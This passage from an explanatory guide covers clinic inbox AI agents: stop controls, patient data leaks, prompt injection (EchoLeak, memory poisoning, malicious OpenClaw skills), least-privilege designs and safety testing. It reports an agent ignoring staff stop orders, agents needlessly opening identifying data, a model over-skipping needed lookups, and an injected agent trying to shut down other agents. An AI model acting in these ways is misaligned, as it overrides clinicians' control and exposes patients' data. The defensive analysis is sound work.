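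Finally, the clinic needs a stop control that works even when the agent ignores instructions. Yue typed her orders into a chat with the agent, which carried on. The control should cut off the agent's access to the record and the calendar and cancel any actions still waiting to run. Every nurse and doctor on duty should be able to use it from a phone or any computer in the building, without asking the IT department.

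Even a good stop control works only after someone notices the problem. In the three minutes Yue spent sending messages, an agent that cancelled one appointment every two seconds would cancel 90. The connector should therefore have its own limit, such as five cancellations an hour, and block the agent when it reaches that limit. Once the agent has stopped, staff need a list of everything it changed, taken from the record's log rather than the agent's memory, so they can call the patients whose appointments were cancelled.

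## How patient data can leak

A leaked diagnosis can't be taken back once a stranger has read it, unlike a cancelled appointment, which staff can rebook. An agent can leak patient data by making an ordinary mistake, opening records it doesn't need, or following instructions that an outsider put in a message. It can also leak data because someone has tampered with its software.

### Where the data goes

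A man writes to his clinic through the patient portal: "I've missed three days of my HIV tablets. Does it matter?" To judge how urgent this is, the agent opens his medication list, recent blood tests and next appointment. Screening this short message therefore puts much of his chart into the agent's working text.

The language model usually processes text on a technology company's servers. Copies of patient data made during this process can lose the protection that the original had. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested a program that writes medical reports. Its database had strict access rules, but the program copied patients' records into temporary data held by the user's browser, where a logged-in user with the right software could read and change them.

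The man's diagnosis may also remain in the agent's memory, its logs or its saved answers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word and other Office programs, stores users' requests and its own answers in each user's mailbox, according to NHS England's guidance page *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. So if a nurse asks Copilot to summarise the man's email and then deletes the email, the summary may remain. A model could also retain patients' records if it was trained on them. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that is given a woman's rare blood-clotting results and produces the treatment history of a real patient from its training data. NHS England says Copilot isn't trained on an organisation's data.

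Finally, patient data can leak through anything the agent can send. Portal replies, emails and calendar invitations are the obvious routes, but a web search can also contain patient data. A request for an image on an outside server can too, because the image's web address can include text from the chart.

### Ordinary mistakes

*Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* also gives a simpler scenario, in which a hospital's note-writing software puts one patient's name into another patient's discharge note. An inbox agent could make the same mistake in a reply, especially if it handles several patients in one session. The program that Kearns tested opened one conversation at start-up and reused it for every request, and Kearns showed that one user could extract another patient's report from it.

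A reply sent to the correct address can also reach the wrong person. Many parents can read their children's portal messages. If a 15-year-old asks about contraception and the agent replies through the family's shared account, a parent may see the reply even though the software delivered it as intended.

Staff calendars can expose sensitive patient data, as a case that didn't involve AI shows. In August 2019, the Minneapolis hospital system Children's Minnesota learned that a faulty setting let people outside its network view some staff members' calendars. The fault may have dated back to December 2011, according to its *Notice of Privacy Incident* (2019). Entries could include a patient's name, date of birth, record number and insurer, the time and place of the appointment, and the name of the procedure or the doctor. The hospital notified 37,942 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's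 *Children's Minnesota alerts nearly 38,000 patients of privacy incident*.

The hospital had no indication that anyone had looked at the entries or misused them. But a child's name next to a cancer specialist's strongly suggests a diagnosis, even if the entry contains nothing else. An agent that shares a clinician's calendar to arrange a meeting could reveal the same information, so it should send only a list of free times.

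Software can also fail to apply a privacy setting that users rely on. Office users can label an email confidential to keep Copilot from processing it. In January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that made Copilot's chat feature summarise labelled emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected emails in the Sent and Drafts folders and bypassed organisations' rules against data loss. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* attributes the problem to a coding error, which Microsoft has corrected.

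The bug was probably less serious than it sounded in the headlines, because Copilot draws on files that its user already has permission to open. You learn nothing new from a summary of your own sent mail. But the summary puts the content in another place, and a doctor's Sent folder can hold much of what patients wrote, because replies often quote the original message.

Such errors matter more as more health workers use these tools. The NHS plans to give Copilot to 505,000 staff, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff*. NHS England advises that Copilot agents should not access health record or triage systems, but it accepts that Outlook may contain emails about patients. It also warns that Copilot may bring up files that a user should never have had permission to see. These permission errors predate Copilot, but few people would have found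 the files by browsing.

### More access than the task needs

An agent with permission to open a record may open it even when the task does not require it. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often this happens. They gave five language models 100 synthetic patient records and three tools. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without names or dates. The third returned ten identifying details, such as name, address and insurance number, and came with a notice restricting it to tasks that required those details.

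Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed no identifying details. The researchers ran 374,000 trials in all, varying the agent's standing instructions and how the user made the request. For every trial, they recorded whether the model opened the identifying details and whether any appeared in its answer.

When the user simply asked for the task, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus opened the identifying details needlessly in 0.3 to 1.3 percent of trials. When the user claimed, without proof, that all tool use had been approved, they did so in 43 to 76 percent. Under the strictest written policy, the three models still made needless lookups in 1.3 to 6.7 percent of trials across all types of request. In about half to nine-tenths of those cases, the answer contained no identifying detail, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed the lookup.

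Few clinicians would falsely claim approval, so the rates for simple requests are a better guide to ordinary use. When standing instructions urged the agent to gather all available information, the three models opened the identifying details in 14 to 97 percent of trials. This result is more worrying, because a clinic that wanted thorough triage might well write such an instruction.

The two other models did much better. Claude Opus 4.8 never opened identifying details needlessly, and GPT-5.5 stopped doing so once its instructions included a plain request for restraint. This comparison is rough, because these two models went through the trials only once and the settings differed.

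When an agent looks up patient details it doesn't need, it does some harm even if its answer reveals none of them. The details go to the company that runs the model, which may keep them in its logs. They also enter the agent's working text, where an attacker's instructions could lead the agent to misuse them.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a message or document that an agent mistakes for an instruction and follows. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review for health systems, calls an injection direct when it comes from the person using the model. An inbox agent is more exposed to indirect injection, which arrives in something the agent reads.

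Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the message it is reading as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the two. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, therefore treats injection as a structural feature with no simple fix. A patient portal offers some protection because senders need an account. But an attacker can take over a patient's account, and a clinic also receives attachments, forwarded emails and letters from outside.

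Researchers at Aim Security found the best-known case, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could extract internal data by sending a single email, and the recipient didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack got past several protections, including a classifier that Microsoft had built to catch injection attempts. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and the fix was in place by June. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is fair in that it worked on a widely used product, but there is no sign that criminals used it.

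Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as another example of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data even if each part works correctly, so testing the parts separately would not reveal the problem. For example, a message could instruct the agent to reply with a patient's chart. The connector returns a chart that the agent has permission to open, the model follows the message's instructions, as its developers intended, and the mail server delivers the chart to whoever wrote the message.

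A clinical inbox agent, almost by definition, reads strangers' messages, opens charts and sends replies. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of leak.

Adding a new source of data can also make an old permission dangerous. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of Alice, who lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker could get the calendar by asking for a meeting, so the paper doesn't count it as a leak if an injected instruction makes the agent send it. But if the agent later gains access to a private reset code, another injection could make it include the code in the same kind of reply, even though Alice's rule about meetings hasn't changed.

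The paper's definition is useful for separating bad rules from successful attacks, but in a clinic the bad rules may be the bigger problem. If the clinic's calendar resembles those at Children's Minnesota, a rule that sends it to everyone who requests a meeting exposes patient data without any attack.

#### How often injection succeeds

Several studies have measured prompt injection against medical models, but most count unsafe advice rather than leaked data. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The models gave the unsafe recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In one scenario, the team then tried to make GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommend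 thalidomide to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts.

These rates are alarming, but the researchers gave the attacker a lot of control. They altered the patient's words before they reached the model, as malicious code in the patient's browser might do. Someone who can only send the clinic a message has less control. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may resist such attacks better.

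*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested systems in which several language models work together on a medical question. Without a defence, injection succeeded in 53.7 percent of cases against one system running on a medical model and 44.9 percent against another. On a set of medical exam questions, the paper's defence cut the success rate to between 4 and 7 percent, compared with 10 to 24 percent for the best existing defence.

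That existing defence scans for injected instructions. It flagged nothing on two other test sets, because the planted texts were written to persuade the model and contained no instructions. This is a serious limit for a clinic, where a false but plausible medical statement can do as much damage as a command.

*The Model Knows Better* also points out that some detectors leave a flagged record without an answer, whereas its own method removes only the suspicious sentences. A detector that discards flagged messages from an inbox would itself be dangerous, since a patient in trouble might trigger it by accident, so flagged messages should go to a nurse.

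The usual success rate counts a trivial change of format the same as a dangerous recommendation, so *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases, scores serious clinical harm separately.

Kearns tested the setup closest to an agent connected to health records. Kearns compared the original report-writing program, in which one agent had every tool and all the data, with a redesign that split the work among several agents and gave each only the data and tools for its part. Kearns ran five small models through 40 attack scenarios in both versions, placing the attacker's text either in a free-text field of the patient's encounter or in a record that the agent retrieved.

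| What the attacker wanted | Trials per version | Successes, single agent | Successes, redesign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the diagnosis through a free-text field | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Make the agent use a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Seven of the single agent's nine disclosures revealed patient records, while the redesign's three revealed only its instructions, its list of tools or technical details. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still tried to follow the attacker's instructions, but a fixed list of permitted tools blocked the call. The redesign therefore stopped these attacks without making the models more resistant to manipulation.

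Limiting the agent's access hardly helped against attacks that changed a diagnosis in a free-text field, because an agent needs no extra access to write a different diagnosis in a report it is already writing. The most persistent attacks imitated a clinician's authority, and a filter that screened requests for suspicious text let them through. The equivalent in an inbox would be a message written to make the agent rate it routine or urgent, which limits on access can't prevent.

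These results are fairly good evidence that restricting access protects records, though the number of leaks was small, falling from seven to none. Kearns designed the attacks and the defences, scored the results alone, ran each attack once per model, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the outcomes. The redesign also changed many things at once. It had little downside, since reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer and their accuracy rose from 72.5 to 86.5 percent.

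#### Injection through memory

If an agent stores an injected instruction, the instruction can outlast the message that carried it. *Caging the Agents* describes an agent whose memory contained a link to a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider later changed the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested how well false memories compete with genuine ones. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 6 percent of the time when the agent retrieved three memories per question and 38 percent when it retrieved ten. According to the paper, attacks should be harder in healthcare, where systems hold millions of records. But this protection may be limited, because an agent answering a question about one patient would presumably retrieve memories about that patient, and there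 may be only a handful.

### Malicious add-ons and a hijacked agent

OpenClaw's users share add-ons, called skills, on a marketplace named ClawHub. Lee, Wang and Kho, who argue against using OpenClaw with patients, cite a campaign that placed more than 1,200 malicious skills there. Researchers who investigated the campaign broadly support this claim, although their counts vary. The security company Koi discovered the campaign on February 1, 2026, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. SC Media reports that Koi audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones (12 percent), 335 of which seemed to belong to the same campaign. By late February, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) put the number at over 1,000. The marketplace was growing quickly, which probably explains much of the difference.

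Many of the skills posed as productivity or cryptocurrency tools and installed software that steals information. According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw doesn't isolate these add-ons from the agent's own authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. In a hospital, the record system would show only the agent opening charts, as it does all day. Lee, Wang and Kho count more than 800 community tools for medical uses of OpenClaw, so a hospital would have many to check.

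A flaw in OpenClaw let any website take full control of an agent running on its owner's computer, without any action by the owner. Oasis Security discovered the flaw and demonstrated the takeover from start to finish. OpenClaw's control program too readily trusted connections from the owner's own computer, including those opened by a web page in the owner's browser. An attacker who controlled the agent could read private messages and take files from connected devices.

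Lee, Wang and Kho's description is slightly too strong. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls the flaw "serious, but conditional", because the owner has to open a malicious page and the attacker has to guess a password. But the program didn't limit the number of guesses, which is the weakness listed in NVD's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), the US government's entry for the flaw. Oasis found that a password chosen by a person would probably be guessed. Oasis sells software for controlling agents' access, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenClaw's own developers rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it within 24 hours.

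Version 2026.2.25 and later include the fix. The flaw shows that keeping an agent on a local computer doesn't keep outsiders away from it. Oasis also warns that employees often install such agents without telling the IT department, and a hospital can't update software it doesn't know about.

### A hospital version of OpenClaw

*When OpenClaw Meets Hospital* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would remove many of these weaknesses. Like OpenClaw, the design builds an agent from skills, but it applies least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker has fooled the language model.

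Each agent would run under its own restricted user account. It could not open outbound connections, load new code or read files outside its assigned folders. It would act only through skills that the hospital had audited, and each skill would reach internal systems, such as the laboratory database, through a narrow connector.

Agents would share information by reading and writing shared records, never by sending each other messages. Suppose the man who missed his HIV tablets had an agent. It would add the missed doses to his medication log, and the system would notify his doctor's agent. That agent would read the entry, look up his history and write a new follow-up plan, which the man's agent would then read. The system would record every change in a log that it can add to but not rewrite, so staff could see who wrote what and when.

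Yang and colleagues report no test of this proposal. In principle, it would block an unaudited add-on and stop an agent from sending data to an outside server. It would not remove the risk of injection, because the doctor's agent would still read text that the patient's side wrote.

The design also allows data to leak through the follow-up plan. The man's agent can read the plan, so anything the doctor's agent writes there reaches him. The proposal assigns agents by role, and a doctor's agent would need the records of many patients. If an injected entry caused it to copy another patient's details into the plan, those details would leak without an outbound connection.

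Yang and colleagues leave the connection to existing record systems, such as Epic's, for later work. Those systems hold most of the patient data, so much of the hard security work would be in designing that connection.

### Limiting what a leak can reach

A clinic can close the gap in the hospital design by limiting the agent's access to one patient and one task at a time. When a message arrives, ordinary software identifies the portal account that sent it and gives the agent temporary access to that patient's chart only. In a practice with 2,000 patients, a successful injection could then reach one chart, usually the attacker's own, instead of 2,000. The limit is imperfect because a mother may write about two children, and notes about one patient often mention relatives.

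A separate check before each lookup can limit access further. Lee, Banerjee and Lee applied such checks to 1,356 needless and 3,832 necessary lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it let through 12 needless lookups and blocked 48 necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 let through no needless lookups and blocked 22 necessary ones. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no mistakes, but this was guaranteed because it used the researchers' own labels. The two models also received the rule that the researchers had used to label the tasks, so results would probably be worse in a clinic with free-text messages, where someone first has to work out what the task is.

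The clinic can also separate the part that reads messages from the part that can send them. A language model might read each message but only be able to fill in a form with an urgency level, a topic and a queue. Ordinary software would then act on the form without receiving the message. Kearns describes CaMeL, a research system based on a similar separation, which keeps retrieved text from changing what the program does next. It solved most of the tasks in a general test of agents, but was somewhat less useful than an unrestricted agent. A model limited to filling in a form can't draft replies, and an attacker can still get it to choose the wrong urgency level.

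Blocking outbound connections stops an agent from contacting a server that the clinic hasn't approved. EchoLeak and the malicious add-ons both depended on such a connection. The agent still has to be able to reply to the patient, so software should fix the reply's recipient in advance and hold any reply that contains another patient's name or record number. That check would miss a reply that describes another patient without naming them.

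If the hospital runs the language model on its own computers, patients' messages don't go to an outside company. Data can still leak in other ways, since a local model can follow an injected instruction just as a remote one can. A local model may also miss urgent messages more often than the best remote model, as happened in the epilepsy clinic's test.

Keeping data for only a short time limits how much a thief can find. A clinic could delete an agent's working text when the session ends, but if it deletes everything, it can't investigate why the agent missed an urgent message. As a compromise, it could keep a long-term log of which records the agent opened, when and for which task, and delete the agent's copies of their contents within days. Lee, Banerjee and Lee recommend recording the purpose of each lookup, because an unnecessary one may leave no other trace. Somebody has to read the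 log to find a leak, and by then the leak has already happened.

### What less access costs

An agent that can open less of the chart has less information for judging a message. If it couldn't see that the woman with the sore throat took methotrexate, it could reasonably call her message routine. The tightest privacy settings could therefore cause more missed emergencies, which may do more harm than the leaks those settings prevent.

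Protecting privacy and giving complete answers conflict less over identifying details than over clinical ones. In the trials by Lee, Banerjee and Lee, three models opened names and addresses needlessly, but their answers were not noticeably more complete when they did. A triage agent seldom needs a patient's surname or insurance number, and ordinary software can add them to the reply afterwards. Clinical notes are harder to handle because names, relatives and employers appear throughout the text.

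Restrictions can also make an agent too cautious. When instructed to show restraint, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4 percent of the lookups of identifying details that its tasks required. Those were tasks like confirming a date of birth, where a skipped lookup is obvious. If an agent similarly failed to open a medication list, the nurse would see only a message with a low rating.

A clinic could give the agent a short standard set of information with every message, such as current drugs, main diagnoses, recent test results and recent hospital stays. The agent could request other records by naming each one and giving a reason. Staff need a way to override a refusal, with each override logged, or they will find ways around the system. If the agent can't get a record it asks for, the message should go to a nurse with a note of what is missing, and the agent should not be able to rate the message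 as routine.

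## Testing an agent before use and checking it afterwards

A clinic can't tell from a demonstration whether an agent is safe, because an emergency the agent has marked as routine looks the same on the screen as a routine message. Staff have to search for such errors, first in old messages and then in live use. They won't have time to search equally hard for every kind of error, so they should decide beforehand which kinds matter most.

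### Ranking the failures

Hospitals have a standard method for this, called failure mode and effects analysis. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* describes how a team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability. In the usual version, each score runs from 1 to 10. Confusingly, a high detectability score means that staff are unlikely to notice the failure before it does harm. The team multiplies the three scores and starts with the failure that has the highest product.

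The scores below are illustrative, and a clinic would have to set its own.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed item: the agent rates a refill request that mentions fainting as routine | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |
| Misordered item: a message about chest tightness waits overnight behind questions about anxiety | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Wrong action: the agent cancels a follow-up X-ray that the patient still needs | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
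| Leak: a reply contains another patient's test result | 6 | 2 | 5 | 60 |

The missed item comes first mainly because it is hard to detect. If staff could spot it easily enough to lower its detection score from 9 to 3, its product would fall to 108, below those of the misordered item and the wrong action. Having a nurse glance at every routine message the same afternoon might justify the lower score, but a monthly audit would not, because it would find the message too late to help the patient.

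Multiplying the scores can give misleading results. A leak of 2,000 charts might score 10 × 1 × 6, and a stream of needless flags about parking 2 × 10 × 3. Both products are 60, although the leak is more serious. A sensible team therefore deals with the most severe failures whatever their product.

The method also takes a lot of staff time and depends heavily on expert judgement. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) had four language models suggest further failures for a radiotherapy planning system. A clinic could do the same for an inbox agent, but it would still need tests to find out how likely each failure is.

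### Past messages

It is safest to start testing with messages that staff have already dealt with. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "sandbox" at Johns Hopkins University, a test environment separate from the live health record. The researchers loaded it with 6,941 requests for medical advice from the portal accounts of 497 older adults. A language model judged whether the patient or a carer had written each message, separated clinical from administrative requests, flagged urgent messages and drafted replies. This took about five seconds and cost at most around 4 cents per message.

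Nothing the model produced in the sandbox could reach a patient, so the team could try different prompts freely and look for mistakes. The model sometimes attributed a message to a carer when the patient had only mentioned a spouse. Some drafts were long and generic and did not address the patient's concern. Clinicians who tried the sandbox asked for more of the patient's background because they could not judge the output properly without it.

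The tutorial gives no accuracy figures because the team was testing whether the sandbox worked. To measure accuracy, a clinic needs clinicians to label the messages. Moura Junior and colleagues asked their raters to record how urgent each message was and how confident they were. The confidence ratings help separate the agent's clear mistakes from cases that clinicians also find difficult.

Removing patients' names from old messages can distort the test. The Johns Hopkins masking software missed four of what must have been 82 real identifiers in a check, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential. The software also masked some drug names by mistake, which could lead a clinic to blame the agent for an error that the masking caused.

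The chart can also reveal the answer. If an agent tested on last year's messages can open the whole chart, it may read that a man who wrote about a swollen calf was admitted to hospital two days later with a clot. The clinic has to show the agent each chart as it stood when the message arrived.

Labelling test data often takes longer than running the test. *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Mass General Brigham that reads clinical notes for side effects of immunotherapy, a cancer treatment that can make the immune system attack healthy organs. Labelling the notes took about six months, with two people labelling each note and an oncologist settling disagreements. On these notes, the agent had a sensitivity of 84 percent, and 95 percent of its detections were correct.

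Testing an agent on past messages can show how often it misjudges text and allows a fair comparison of two versions, but it can't establish whether the live connector covers every folder, how quickly a warning reaches someone, or what that person does next.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the clinic runs the agent on live data while nobody acts on its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, point out that such a trial can also help a hospital choose thresholds and test data security and workflow.

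A silent trial can count alerts before any of them reach staff. *Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* describes software that prompted emergency staff to consider palliative care. The software ran silently for four weeks in 2018 and would have produced 844 alerts in about 9,000 patient encounters. A silent trial of an inbox agent could similarly show how many flags each nurse would receive per shift, and whether messages from every folder reach the agent.

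Accuracy is harder to measure when the patient record doesn't show the right answer. At Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, software predicted how long patients would stay and stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes this test, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months. The record gave each child's actual length of stay, so nobody had to judge it. With messages, a clinician has to read each one and decide whether it was urgent, because the record doesn't show that in the same way.

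Many silent trials do little or none of this checking. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 papers published from 2015 to 2025. Most gave technical scores, but far fewer reported checking the software's output against the clinical facts at the site. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist for these trials and quotes Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, who wants them to become mandatory. That would be worthwhile only if the rules also required this checking.

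The standard used to judge the agent's answers matters too. *The silent trial* describes a tool that checks ultrasound images for blocked kidneys. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate also depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement. A clinic would make a similar mistake if it counted a message as urgent whenever a doctor answered it the same day, and it might reward the agent for favouring polite, well-written messages.

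A silent trial is a less thorough test for an agent that acts than for one that only sorts messages. If the agent proposes asking a patient about fever, nobody sends the question, so the clinic can't learn what the agent would have done after the patient's answer.

A silent trial also poses an ethical problem if the agent flags a message about chest pain that no nurse has opened. Leaving the message alone would keep the trial silent, but the patient could die. The clinic should have someone outside the care team review the flags throughout the day and step in when necessary, even if this slightly alters the results.

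The Mass General Brigham agent ran silently for three months. Over 12 weeks of new notes, it met all four minimum standards the team had set for using it.

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| F1 score for detecting any side effect | at least 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Share of detections that were correct | at least 80% | 92% |
| Median time to alert | under 2 days | 24 hours |
| Share of labels that a human reviewer disagreed with | under 10% | 2% |

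None of these is sensitivity on its own. The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and it can hide a dangerous change in either:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

An agent with 80 percent precision and 90 percent sensitivity has an F1 score of 0.85. An agent with 95 percent precision and 77 percent sensitivity has the same score but misses more than twice as many urgent items. Gallifant and colleagues required a sensitivity above 75 percent at an earlier stage, but a triage agent that only just met that standard would still miss almost a quarter of urgent items.

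The standards suit the agent's first job, finding patients for a research biobank within 96 hours, because a day's delay does little harm in that work. A clinic that applied the two-day limit to patient messages would be making a serious mistake.

### Auditing the unflagged messages

To find emergencies that the agent missed, clinicians have to read a random sample of the messages it set aside and count the emergencies among them. Even if they find none, the true rate of missed emergencies could be above zero, and the clinic needs to know how high it could be.

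Suppose a share p of unflagged messages is hazardous. The chance that a random sample of n messages contains no hazard is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", which the statistician James Hanley popularised in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damaged blood vessels. Some reports covered so few operations that the true rate could have been as high as 12 in 100.

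A clinic that audits 300 unflagged messages and finds no hazard can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the clinic would have to read about 3,000 messages and again find no hazard, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. If the agent flagged about one message in ten, the practice with 2,000 patients would need about eight months to receive 3,000 unflagged messages.

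Even a good agent can easily fail this test. If its true hazard rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 messages without a hazard. A clinic should therefore plan a larger audit that allows one or two hazards.

| Hazards found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Messages needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
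| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

The clinic has to decide in advance how many messages to test. If it keeps adding messages after each disappointing result until the results look acceptable, the 95 percent figure no longer holds.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 is also less strict than it sounds. If 10 of every 1,000 messages are urgent and the agent leaves about 900 unflagged, it can miss an average of 0.9 of the 10 urgent messages, or 9 percent, and still meet the limit. If 80 of every 1,000 messages were urgent, the same limit would allow it to miss only about 1 percent of them.

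The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every hazard. If they notice only 80 percent, an audit that finds none must cover about 3,750 messages to support the same conclusion. Auditors who know they are reading unflagged messages may also expect to find nothing, so the clinic should mix in some flagged ones and hide the agent's ratings.

A small audit can still identify a bad agent quickly. Of the messages that the Medicaid screen left unflagged, 4.4 percent were hazardous, so reading about 70 of them would have given a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hazardous message. A clinic could therefore start with a few hundred messages and do the larger audit only if the agent does well.

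### Live use while staff still read everything

After a successful silent trial, the clinic can show staff the agent's flags and ratings while nurses continue to read every message the same day. This is the first stage that tests whether staff respond to the flags and ratings. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends that early live studies log what the agent did, when clinicians overrode it, when it declined to answer and when it passed a case to a person.

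When nurses see the agent's ratings before recording their own, the clinic can't easily measure how well the agent and the staff would each do alone, because automation bias may lead nurses to agree with the agent. The clinic could hide the agent's rating on a random tenth of messages until the nurse has recorded hers. An independent panel could then label the same messages and count what the nurse and the agent each missed, which would give the clinic a fair comparison.

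Patients' outcomes can also mislead once staff act on the flags. Suppose the agent flags a message from a man with heart failure, a nurse arranges a change to his medication, and he stays out of hospital. An auditor who judged flags by hospital admissions would call that one a false alarm. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* warns that software can appear to get worse for this reason even when its performance is stable. Auditors should therefore judge each flag by what the message and the chart showed when the message arrived.

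### Relying on the agent, and when to stop

Reading every message protects patients but saves little time, so the clinic eventually has to let staff read certain unflagged messages later or not at all. It would be sensible to start with one type, such as automated notices, and to have a nurse keep reading every message from a patient until the audits justify a change.

Before this stage begins, the clinic should write down what would make it stop, since people who have spent a year installing an agent will be tempted to explain away its errors. It should stop immediately after some events, such as an action on the wrong patient or a leak. For missed messages, the clinic could audit 500 unflagged messages a month and stop if it finds three or more hazards. If the true rate of hazards among unflagged messages were 1 in 1,000, the agent would fail a given audit by chance about 1.4 percent of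 the time, and would fail at least one audit in about one year in six. If the rate were 1 in 100, it would fail a given audit 88 percent of the time.

When a clinic stops using the agent, staff have to go back to reading everything themselves, which they can't do if the clinic has already cut the nurses' hours. The clinic should keep enough staff available for this until the agent has a long track record.

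### Seeded messages and alarms for silence

An audit is slow, and a broken connector can hide every message in a folder within seconds. The clinic can check faster by sending seeded messages, invented ones with a known correct rating, through the live system. For example, it could create a fictional patient, send a photo of a swollen calf to the folder that the surgical nurses share, and time how long a nurse takes to respond. This tests every step from the connector to the person on duty.

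Ghafouri tested checking software in a similar way, but planted the errors in a simulated record. In a live clinic, the fictional patient needs an ordinary name so that neither the staff nor the agent can recognise the test. The software must also block any real order, bill or ambulance call that the test triggers. Staff should know that the clinic sends test messages, but not when it sends them.

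Seeded messages can make an agent look better than it is, because people who invent emergencies tend to describe them clearly. The Medicaid study found this gap between written cases and real messages. A clinic could reduce it by reusing real messages that the agent once missed, with the personal details changed. By the rule of three, even if 60 seeded messages all reach a nurse in time, up to 5 percent of similar messages could still be missed or delayed.

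The clinic also needs an alarm for when the agent stops working, because a broken agent and a quiet night both produce an empty list. If the agent normally flags 10 messages a day, a day with no flags would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 days, so an alarm triggered by a day with no flags would be reliable. If it normally flags two a night, about one night in seven would have no flags even if the agent were working, and staff would soon ignore the alarm.

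After every round, even when it has nothing to flag, the agent should report how many messages it has read. A separate program should alert a person if the report is late or the number doesn't match the portal's count. OpenClaw discards the all-clear reply, which would be a poor choice in a clinic because the reply is useful evidence that the agent is still running.

Silent failures are common in older clinical software. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a survey of chief medical informatics officers found that nearly all their health systems had had malfunctions in the software that issues clinical alerts, and most had had one within the past year. Many such faults go undetected for some time. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* describes cases at US veterans' hospitals. In one, a clinician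 had chosen to be notified only of abnormal results, but the system had no cut-off for "abnormal" for one laboratory test, so the clinician was not notified when that test's result was abnormal. In another, a faulty printer left more than 1,000 test-result letters unprinted.

### Testing again after a change

A clinic's test results apply only to the version of the agent it tested. The company behind the language model may update it, someone may reword the prompt, or the hospital may upgrade its record software. Gallifant and colleagues warn that a vendor's unannounced upgrade can invalidate earlier evidence of safety.

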